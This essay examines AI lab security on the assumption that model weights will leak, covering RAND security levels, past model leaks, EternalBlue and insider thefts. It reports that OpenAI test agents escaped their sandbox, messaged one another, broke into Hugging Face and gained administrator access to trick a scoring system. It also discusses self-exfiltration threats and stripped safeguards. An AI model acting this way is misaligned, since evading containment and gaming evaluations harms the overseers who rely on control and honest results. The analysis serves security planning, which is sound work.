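# Planning AI lab safety policies on the assumption that model weights will eventually leak

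## What a weight leak is and why a lab would plan for one

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They determine nearly everything the model can do, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model and change it. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these models are called open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access over the internet, so those models are called closed. A weight leak is any event that puts a copy of a closed model's weights in unauthorised hands. Hackers, employees, partner companies, careless mistakes and, in principle, the model itself can all cause one.

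A company has reason to write its safety policies for a world in which a stranger eventually has its model weights, rather than assume they will stay secret, even if it doesn't think a leak is near. A leaked copy can't be recalled, and Anthropic, for one, has said in print that it cannot yet keep the most capable attackers away from its weights.

### What a thief gets

The American research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight security. It concentrated on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about making a model: the data, the training methods and the computing. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND's figure, now two years old, was under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model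 reads and writes (about 750 words). At that price, the estimated cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. Frontier weights take up several terabytes, so a laptop can't run them. Governments and large cloud companies already own suitable machines, but a criminal would have to rent them. The developer shouldn't expect much protection from keeping the architecture secret, because many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

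The thief also doesn't get the developer's serving software, support staff or next model. Because the field moves fast, a stolen copy is likely to fall behind newer models unless the thief trains it further, but it can still do whatever it could do on the day of the theft.

### Which safeguards survive

External safeguards are separate from the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes several for its more capable models: classifiers that screen requests for help with biological and chemical weapons in real time, vetting of customers who want an exemption from those classifiers, and monitoring after the fact. All of these depend on Anthropic handling the traffic, so none of them apply when someone runs leaked weights on their own machines.

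Built-in safeguards are part of the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, or the absence of dangerous knowledge that the developer kept out of training. Anyone who obtains the weights gets these safeguards too, but may be able to undo them with further training. Anthropic gives Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, extra training that makes it refuse less often, and anyone who holds a model's weights can do that kind of training. Missing knowledge is presumably harder to restore than a trained refusal is to remove, since the thief would have to supply it. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the danger of theft, was about right that stolen weights would run without some of the safety mechanisms and without any oversight by the developer.

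Two Anthropic models show how much can depend on safeguards outside the weights. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the generally released Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5, but comes with broader blocking classifiers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, where they do. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have the weights of Mythos 5.

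Anthropic's February report lists both classifiers and weight security among its protections, but a theft that gets past the weight security defeats both, because the thief can run the model without the classifiers.

### Why a leak is different from other losses

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The developer can't shut the copy down remotely, and everyone who gets it can make more copies. Lawyers might get a public download link taken down, but they can't get a copy deleted from a private hard drive abroad.

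In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, the credential a program uses to call a model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the key gave access to models including Mythos Preview, then unreleased, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody got the weights. This was unauthorised access, the use of a model by people who should not have it, and Anthropic could end it by its own action. A lab can't do that after a weight leak, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the lab's API key.

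A third case is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This copies the stronger model's capability without copying the file. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs it accuses of copying its models. RAND counts distillation as one way of attacking weights because its study covered mimicry as well as theft. For planning, it seems better to treat the two separately. Distillation produces an imitation and requires a great many queries to the developer, which the developer can watch for and refuse. Someone who steals the weights has the original model and can use it without going through the developer.

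### How weights get out

RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories and found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of them in the real world. Almost anyone could use some of them, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others, such as picking up stray signals from equipment or seizing a building with armed force, are feasible only for states.

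Outside hacking is the most familiar route to a weight leak. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI. They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), and breaking in is only the first step towards stealing terabytes of weights. Still, if three people at a small firm can manage that step with a commercial AI model, a lab can't rely on keeping intruders out.

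The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An attacker may bribe or extort an insider, or get a candidate hired at the company. An insider with legitimate access may also misuse it.

When a lab sells a model through other companies' cloud services, the model's security depends partly on those companies' data centres and staff. Anthropic's February report shows that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was sold through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as by Anthropic directly. RAND adds suppliers of equipment and software, and vendors who hold sensitive information, to the outside companies that affect a lab's security.

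A leak can start with an accident. Someone can misconfigure a storage system or leave a spare copy in a less protected place, and an outsider later finds the weights. One of Anthropic's controls addresses this risk by preventing weights from being written to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

The last route is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the lab. Anthropic lists this among the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, but argues that it would probably catch and contain an attempt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the company's August assessment, thezvi (2026) was "unconvinced that they can reliably stop future self-exfiltration". No incident in the sources on either side involves a model taking its own weights, but models have acted on outside systems when they should not have. Anthropic's *Improving our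 alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a misconfigured test environment let them onto the internet. The models were running without their cyber safeguards for the test. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in that evaluation, and Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review. The late discovery seems to me more worrying than the access itself, because the argument that the company would stop a self-copying model assumes that it would notice in time.

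### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly use a scale from RAND's study to compare how well companies guard their weights. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker a system at that level can likely stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should likely stop | Who that means |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones making untargeted attacks |
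| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
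| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, pursuing the targets they care about most |

The measures get more intrusive at higher levels. SL2 is mostly good industry practice carried out thoroughly, and its threat model excludes insiders. At SL3, a company cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that resists copying, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive steps. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

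These definitions include the word "likely," so a company could meet a given level and still lose its weights to the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop. RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each attack for a single operation, and the study notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter said the assessments found both companies to be at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has researched the practices of both labs, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried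 out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

Anthropic's own documents weaken its objection. Its February report says that ASL-3, the stronger of its two tiers of protection, aims to stop most non-state attackers. The report treats as out of scope state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". That last group includes any insider, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. RAND's SL3, however, is meant to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees. So by the company's own description, its protections leave out a good part of what SL3 requires, and one can reach the conclusion "at or just below" without anonymous sources. The public evidence on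 OpenAI is thinner and amounts to the newspaper's account.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept the same exclusions and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the standard of stopping such attackers. It also gave reasons to expect the problem to get harder. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, and models improve faster than defences mature. As developers restrict other ways to get a model's abilities, by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive.

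The companies could improve their security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen's list of measures includes cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models, which is presumably why the companies haven't taken them all.

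The International AI Safety Report, a review that an international group of experts writes for governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, accounts of the *Financial Times* story describe exposure to theft but report no actual loss. RAND does count one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, but "leak" also includes copies that authorised recipients pass on. The lack of confirmed thefts doesn't reassure me much, because national security experts told RAND that the public never heard about the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

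### What planning for a leak means

A lab that plans for a leak tries to prevent one but adopts no policy that would fail if one occurred. A policy fails if the harm it was meant to prevent becomes likely as soon as an outsider has the weights. Suppose a company learns that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, puts a classifier in front of it, confirms that the classifier works, and releases the product on that basis. If the weights leak, the company loses its reason for thinking the release is safe, because outsiders can run the model without the classifier. A company planning for a leak would also ask what a stranger could do with the model without safeguards, early enough for the answer to change what it builds and keeps. RAND called planning for harm after a theft important but left it outside its study.

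A company that expects to lose its weights should still pay to guard them, because security delays the leak and affects who ends up with the copy, so planning for a leak need not be defeatist. If SL3 works as intended, the most likely successful thief is a government, which may prefer to keep its copy secret, whereas weaker security lets in people who might post the file online. A more serious objection is that the rule, read literally, forbids building anything that would be dangerous if stolen tomorrow, including models that defenders badly want. A company may decide to run that risk for a while, but it should then count the risk as one it has accepted rather than assume that secrecy has removed it.

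Computer security has a similar practice called "assume breach". Practitioners design a network as if an intruder were already inside, so they divide it into compartments, give each account as little access as possible and watch for odd behaviour. RAND asks for something close to this at SL3, where defenders must assume that attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities". Several of Anthropic's controls follow the same logic. For instance, stolen credentials are meant to be useless from outside approved network locations. These measures work while the defender can still remove the intruder and cut off their access. Planning for a leak goes a step further and assumes that the weights are already on someone else's machine.

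Kerckhoffs's principle is the other natural comparison, and it fits less well. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Similarly, a lab would be unwise to rely on thieves not knowing its model's architecture. But the principle depends on keeping all the secrecy in a short key that the owner can replace if the enemy gets it. Weights can't be separated this way because they are both the working system and the secret, and a stolen copy still works after the lab trains a new model.

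Model weights are much larger than a short key, so they take longer to steal. Anthropic makes copying slower still by limiting how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to cross a link of one gigabit per second, but more than eighteen days at ten megabits per second. The delay gives the company time to notice a copy in progress, but the limit doesn't help once the transfer has finished.

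## How AI models and hacking tools have leaked

At least four AI models have leaked to the public since 2022. An intruder stole one from NovelAI, a small company. The other three seem to have been leaked by people the owners had trusted with a copy. The documented harm was small each time, but the models were weak by today's standards, and Meta had planned to release one of them for free the day after it leaked. Leaked hacking tools have done more harm. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in April 2017, and by the end of June attackers had used one of them to disrupt hospitals and paralyse a global shipping line.

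### Four models that got out

| Model | Who had the weights | How they got out | Time to the public copy | Download size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model (October 2022) | The company | An intruder copied them from its code repositories | 3 days after the service launched | About 52 GB |
| Llama (March 2023) | Researchers whom Meta approved | A recipient presumably passed them on | A week after Meta began taking requests | About 220 GB |
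| "miqu" (January 2024) | A few early customers of Mistral | A customer's employee posted them | At most 4 months after training finished | Up to about 50 GB, compressed |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Meta and perhaps a hosting partner | Allegedly through Hugging Face | A day before the official release | About 800 GB |

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that generates stories and pictures, and it had not released its weights to anyone. On 6 October 2022 an intruder got into its repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and a torrent of its source code and image models soon appeared on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with each other, so there is no central copy to remove. Within days hobbyists had the model running in a popular free image program, and they later blended it into their own models. NovelAI told its users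 about the breach. It also sent GitHub a takedown notice dated 30 November (GitHub, 2022), which may have been aimed at the leaked material, but by then the files had been circulating for nearly eight weeks. The damage was commercial, since people could now generate at home what NovelAI charged for, but the company survived and built better models.

Meta shared the first Llama only with researchers. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved researchers case by case and then gave them the full weights. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a torrent of the model appeared on 4chan on 3 March 2023, a week after the company started receiving requests for access. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model. A week after the leak, a programmer released free software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop.

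Meta had intended to share the file with thousands of people outside the company and had no technical way to stop them from copying it. It later counted more than 100,000 requests for access. The company stood by its policy of sharing with researchers but sent takedown notices to some of the sites offering copies. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, worried about fraud and other abuse, asked Meta how it had assessed the risk before release and what it was changing now that the model was available without restraint (Hawley, 2023). In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. No major incident has been traced to the leaked copy, although tracing one would be hard because text carries no reliable sign of which model produced it.

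The French company Mistral shared a model more narrowly, but it still leaked. In late January 2024 an unknown account posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The copy was quantised, meaning that its numbers were stored less precisely to shrink the file. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its model. The watermark may have helped Mistral find the source, but it couldn't undo the leak. Mensch didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the file, but suggested, apparently in good humour, that the poster might credit Mistral.

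Mensch called miqu an old model, trained from Llama 2 so that Mistral could start working with customers quickly. But in users' first tests, according to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, and on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. So a leaked model can still be competitive even if the company has since built better ones. Users soon converted the compressed file back into a form they could train further.

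Llama 3.1 405B is the closest of these cases to a leak of a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second of the 67 models Epoch was tracking when Meta released it on 23 July 2024. A day earlier, a copy had allegedly leaked on Hugging Face and become available through 4chan, according to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, which does not establish who made the mistake. The leak did Meta little harm beyond spoiling the surprise a day early, because Meta was about to publish the weights itself. But the episode shows that people will share a file of about 800 gigabytes if they want its contents.

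Takedowns failed to contain any of these leaks, and a more recent accident at Anthropic suggests that faster legal action wouldn't have helped much. In March 2026 the company published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but no model weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes the cause as a packaging error. Anthropic sent takedown requests in bulk, but The Decoder still counted more than 8,000 copies on GitHub. Source code spreads faster than a model because it is far smaller, but the owner of a leaked model would have the same problem removing copies.

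### Two near misses in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected testers because it thought the model was too dangerous for general release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of other people gained access on the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private Discord group that gathers information about unreleased models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They kept using Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for hacking, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

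Anthropic told reporters it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. This is probably the same event as the API-key theft that Anthropic described in August, since the month, the model and the route through contractors all match. If so, the intruders never had the weights, and Anthropic's 90-minute response came only after they had had access for about two weeks. The intruders were also enthusiasts who showed a journalist what they had, which a spy would not have done.

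The other near miss began at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well its models could attack software. The models ran as AI agents, which take actions on computers over many steps. The main model was an internal research prototype, and the test also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and tried to keep the models off the internet. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways around them.

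According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet through flaws in shared software, and broke into Hugging Face. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers on OpenAI's own networks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they accessed credentials for several internal systems.

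No published account reports that any weights left OpenAI. The company says the cluster supported virtual machines, the isolated computers in which agents work, and doesn't say that it stored weights. The agents also had little reason to want weights. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the transcripts and said the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

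Even so, the incident came close to a leak. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where anyone could download it. In an earlier update, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had used one outside account as a relay and another to store data. Administrator access, a route out and somewhere to put files are most of what an intruder would need to take weights. The agents would still have had to find the weights, get past whatever protected them, and move a much larger file.

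OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July didn't grasp what that meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, Forlini recounts, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI connected the attack to its agents. It disclosed this publicly the next day, although California's AI law did not require a report, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It also deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and promised tighter control over who and what can access its weights.

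### EternalBlue: a patch came before the leak

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, offering to auction hacking tools that turned out to belong to the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools, and prosecutions of NSA insiders for taking secret files home didn't settle the question. The group released a few tools as samples, found no serious buyer, and in January 2017 advertised a set of tools for attacking Windows.

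One tool in that set, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
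| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

Defenders therefore had the patch a month before the public leak and two months before the first big attack, but many computers were still unpatched. That attack, WannaCry, encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The security company Kaspersky estimated that about 98% of the victims were running Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and released a free patch for it only after the attack had begun.

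Warnings alone didn't get the patch installed. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and it estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The health service's technology agency had told trusts in both March and April to install the patch. Hospitals can't always install updates quickly, because updates can break medical equipment and need testing first. A security researcher slowed WannaCry on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. This was lucky, because the attackers could easily have left the check out.

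NotPetya did more damage. Hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the American and British governments attribute the attack to the Russian military. Once inside a company, it spread using two NSA tools, EternalBlue and a related one, along with passwords it found on infected machines. The passwords also let it into patched machines, so a department that had installed the patch could still be infected because another had not. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide total at about $10 billion.

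WannaCry provides unusually good evidence of how much of this harm came from the leak. The security company Symantec found that attackers had used an almost identical version between February and April 2017. That version relied on stolen passwords to spread and infected only a small number of organisations. The May version used EternalBlue and spread worldwide. The leak's contribution is harder to judge for NotPetya, because its developers were skilled and had given it other ways to spread.

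An AI company that plans to warn defenders before a leak should take the patch dates seriously, because it can take months for everyone to install a published fix, and hospitals may be among the last to finish. EternalBlue was in one respect easier to defend against than leaked weights would be, since it used one known flaw and a patched computer was safe from it. A leaked model that is good at finding flaws could look for new ones, so no single patch would deal with it. But a thief would still need computers and some idea of what to do with the model, whereas EternalBlue was ready to use.

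### How long secret exploits stay secret

An exploit is a method or program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and it is most valuable while the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw. The owner can lose that advantage through theft, as the NSA did, or because someone else independently finds the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart measured how long such flaws stay secret. They used a private research group's records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked whether and when each flaw had become public.

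The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after their initial discovery, but a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted a long life. They also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. This share is low compared with the quarter of exploits that lasted less than about eighteen months, probably because a stockpile contains many older exploits that have already survived their riskiest period.

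Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate in *Taking Stock*, a Harvard paper from the same year. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. Between 15% and 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the makers of popular software, where many researchers are looking. Their records leave out unreported flaws, which pushes the rate up. Ablon and Bogart used flaws that one group had kept to itself, and they could count a rediscovery only when it became public. If another country's spies had found the same flaw and kept quiet, they would still have counted it as secret. So the true rate for a secret stockpile is probably above 5.7%, though not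 necessarily as high as 20%.

Both estimates also cover a period when people did nearly all the searching for flaws. OpenAI has written that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws, and its own agents found several unknown ones in a few days in July. The estimates are now best treated as the slow end of the range. Neither paper measured how often people steal secret exploits, which is the more relevant number for a lab worried about its weights.

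### What carries over to frontier weights

The model leaks are strong evidence that weights will get out if a lab gives them to outsiders and asks them not to share them. Meta's leaked after a week, and Mistral's leaked after a few months at most, even though far fewer people had them. The leaks are weak evidence about a lab that keeps its weights on its own guarded systems. Meta intended approved researchers to copy Llama's weights freely, and NovelAI kept its models where someone who got into its code repositories could download them. Neither company had anything like the controls Anthropic describes, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

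Fewer people have access to a frontier lab's weights than had access to Llama's, which should lower the risk of a leak, but it is unclear by how much. Attackers also have more reason to bribe each person with access. These cases are not enough to calculate a leak rate, because that requires knowing how many companies have shared weights privately without a leak, and companies have no reason to publish that.

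File size offers limited protection. Llama 3.1 405B takes about 18 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary home connection speed. Frontier weights may be three or more times as large, so downloading them might take a few days. That would deter casual downloaders but not a government or a criminal group. A thief can also shrink the file, as either Mistral or the leaker did with miqu, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality. Size mainly helps before the weights have left the company, by slowing the first copy.

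Past model leaks did little harm, but a leak from a frontier lab could do more. The leaked models couldn't find new software flaws the way OpenAI's agents did in July, and Meta soon gave away models as good as the ones that had leaked. EternalBlue caused more harm in three months than all four model leaks combined because it let the people who obtained it do something dangerous that they couldn't do before.

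Finally, the public cases are the ones in which somebody wanted publicity, as the posters on 4chan did. A foreign intelligence service doesn't announce what it has. For example, Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group it calls Buckeye had used versions of some of the NSA's tools since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers announced that they had the agency's tools and a year before EternalBlue became public. Symantec thought that Buckeye might have captured the code while the NSA was using it in an attack.

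AI companies can also keep quiet about a breach. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023. OpenAI told its staff but decided not to tell the public, who learned about it only in July 2024, from *The New York Times*. According to TheBlaze's account of that story, sources said the hacker had reached only an employee discussion forum, which is much less serious than stealing a model. Because companies can withhold such news, a count of leaks based on news reports will miss some and date others more than a year late.

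## Insider risk and the chance of a leak over several years

Nobody has shown publicly that an insider took a frontier model's weights. But insiders have copied closely guarded secrets from Google and the CIA, and each organization took most of a year or longer to find out. A lab can't calculate its yearly chance of a leak from these cases, but they help it judge which estimates are plausible. Even at 5% a year, the chance of a leak over five years is about 23% for one developer and about 64% for at least one of four. The lack of known thefts so far is too little evidence to rule out a yearly chance of nearly 15%.

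### Three insiders

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. His job gave him permission to read such files. He copied material into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection even though Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network.

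In December 2023 Google detected a few more uploads by Ding, to a second account, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the 500 earlier files, or that he was running a start-up in China. According to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip on 29 December about his activities in Beijing. They then searched his laptop's activity logs, which Google had held all along but had no reason to check, and found the earlier uploads, the first of them 19 months old.

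A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but doesn't list model weights among the material. Ding's lawyers argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

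In August the judge upheld Ding's trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage ones because prosecutors hadn't shown that he knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge then sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

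xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it noticed a theft much sooner. In August 2025 xAI, in its *Complaint* (2025), accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of stealing trade secrets, fraud and breaking his confidentiality agreement. Li was one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to components across all of xAI's technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. It found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reported.

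Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li allegedly took xAI's "entire code base" and soon faced a restraining order and a criminal investigation. xAI's claims are still allegations. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that case after finding that OpenAI had asked Li routine hiring questions (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). If xAI's account is right, high pay is poor protection against theft, since Li had just received about $7 million from selling shares. By that account, a routine log review found the theft 17 days after it happened, which is fast by the standards of these cases but too late to prevent the loss.

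Joshua Schulte's theft from the CIA is the closest of the three to a weight leak, because of its size. Schulte wrote hacking tools for the agency and had fallen out with colleagues and managers. In April 2016 he used administrator access that he had secretly kept to copy backups of the tools and their documentation, then deleted logs of his actions. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, more than ten months after it happened.

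A CIA task force later estimated that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the agency could reconstruct so little, and the upper figure is several times the size of a frontier model. The task force found that employees had shared administrator passwords, that the system didn't monitor its users, and that they could access old data indefinitely. It also admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known. The finished versions of the tools, which were in a better-protected folder, probably didn't leak. Schulte received a 40-year sentence in 2024 for this and other crimes.

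Ding's method wouldn't work for weights, because several terabytes are too large to pass for ordinary office traffic the way two thousand pages of notes can. Schulte may have moved that much, but from a system that nobody was watching. The main lessons for a lab are that all three men had or once had legitimate access, and that a log helps only if someone reads it. The threat of prison may add little deterrence. A lab employee who sold weights would probably be charged under the same trade-secret law as Ding, who got less than a year. The US Department of Justice announced that an engineer in another trade-secret case got 46 months for taking more than 3,600 files on missile detection and related technology.

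### How common insider breaches are, and how long detection takes

Surveys of ordinary data breaches help put these cases in proportion, although each counts something different. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 10,626 confirmed breaches, of which 35% involved someone inside the organisation. But 73% of these were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. The rest, including deliberate theft, made up about 9% of all breaches. The insider share was about 20% a year earlier, so it probably depends a lot on who sends Verizon data.

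These percentages are shares of the breaches that happened, and they don't measure how likely a company is to have a breach. They may also understate the insider problem at a well-defended lab, because as a lab gets better at keeping hackers out, insiders account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

Estimates of detection time vary even more. The security company Mandiant reported a median of 11 days between intrusion and detection in its 2024 investigations. IBM's 2025 survey of 600 breached organisations found that identifying and containing a breach took an average of 241 days. Much of the gap comes from what each company measured. A few very slow cases raise an average much more than a median, and IBM's figure includes the time spent on containment. Mandiant's cases also include extortion attacks, in which intruders soon reveal themselves to demand payment.

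Neither survey can include breaches that nobody has noticed, so both give too optimistic a picture of quiet theft. The difference between the surveys matters a great deal to a lab that slows transfers out of its network. If copying two terabytes takes eighteen days, a lab that matches Mandiant's median catches the thief about two-thirds of the way through. A lab that takes as long as Google took to find Ding's first uploads catches the thief a year and a half after the copying is finished.

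### People who can use a model and people who can copy it

Most people with "access" to a model can't copy its weights, so headlines about how many people have access can mislead. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that roughly 50,000 people had used its models through human feedback platforms, where workers talk to a model and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), outside vendors vetted these workers, and many vendors couldn't have screened out even a low-level weapons threat. For eleven months the workers' conversations ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons, and the system didn't log flagged conversations for review.

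This was a serious failure to control use of the model. An attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, as Anthropic acknowledged. But workers who typed questions into a website received only text, and the weights stayed on Anthropic's machines. The same was true of the contractors who obtained an API key in April.

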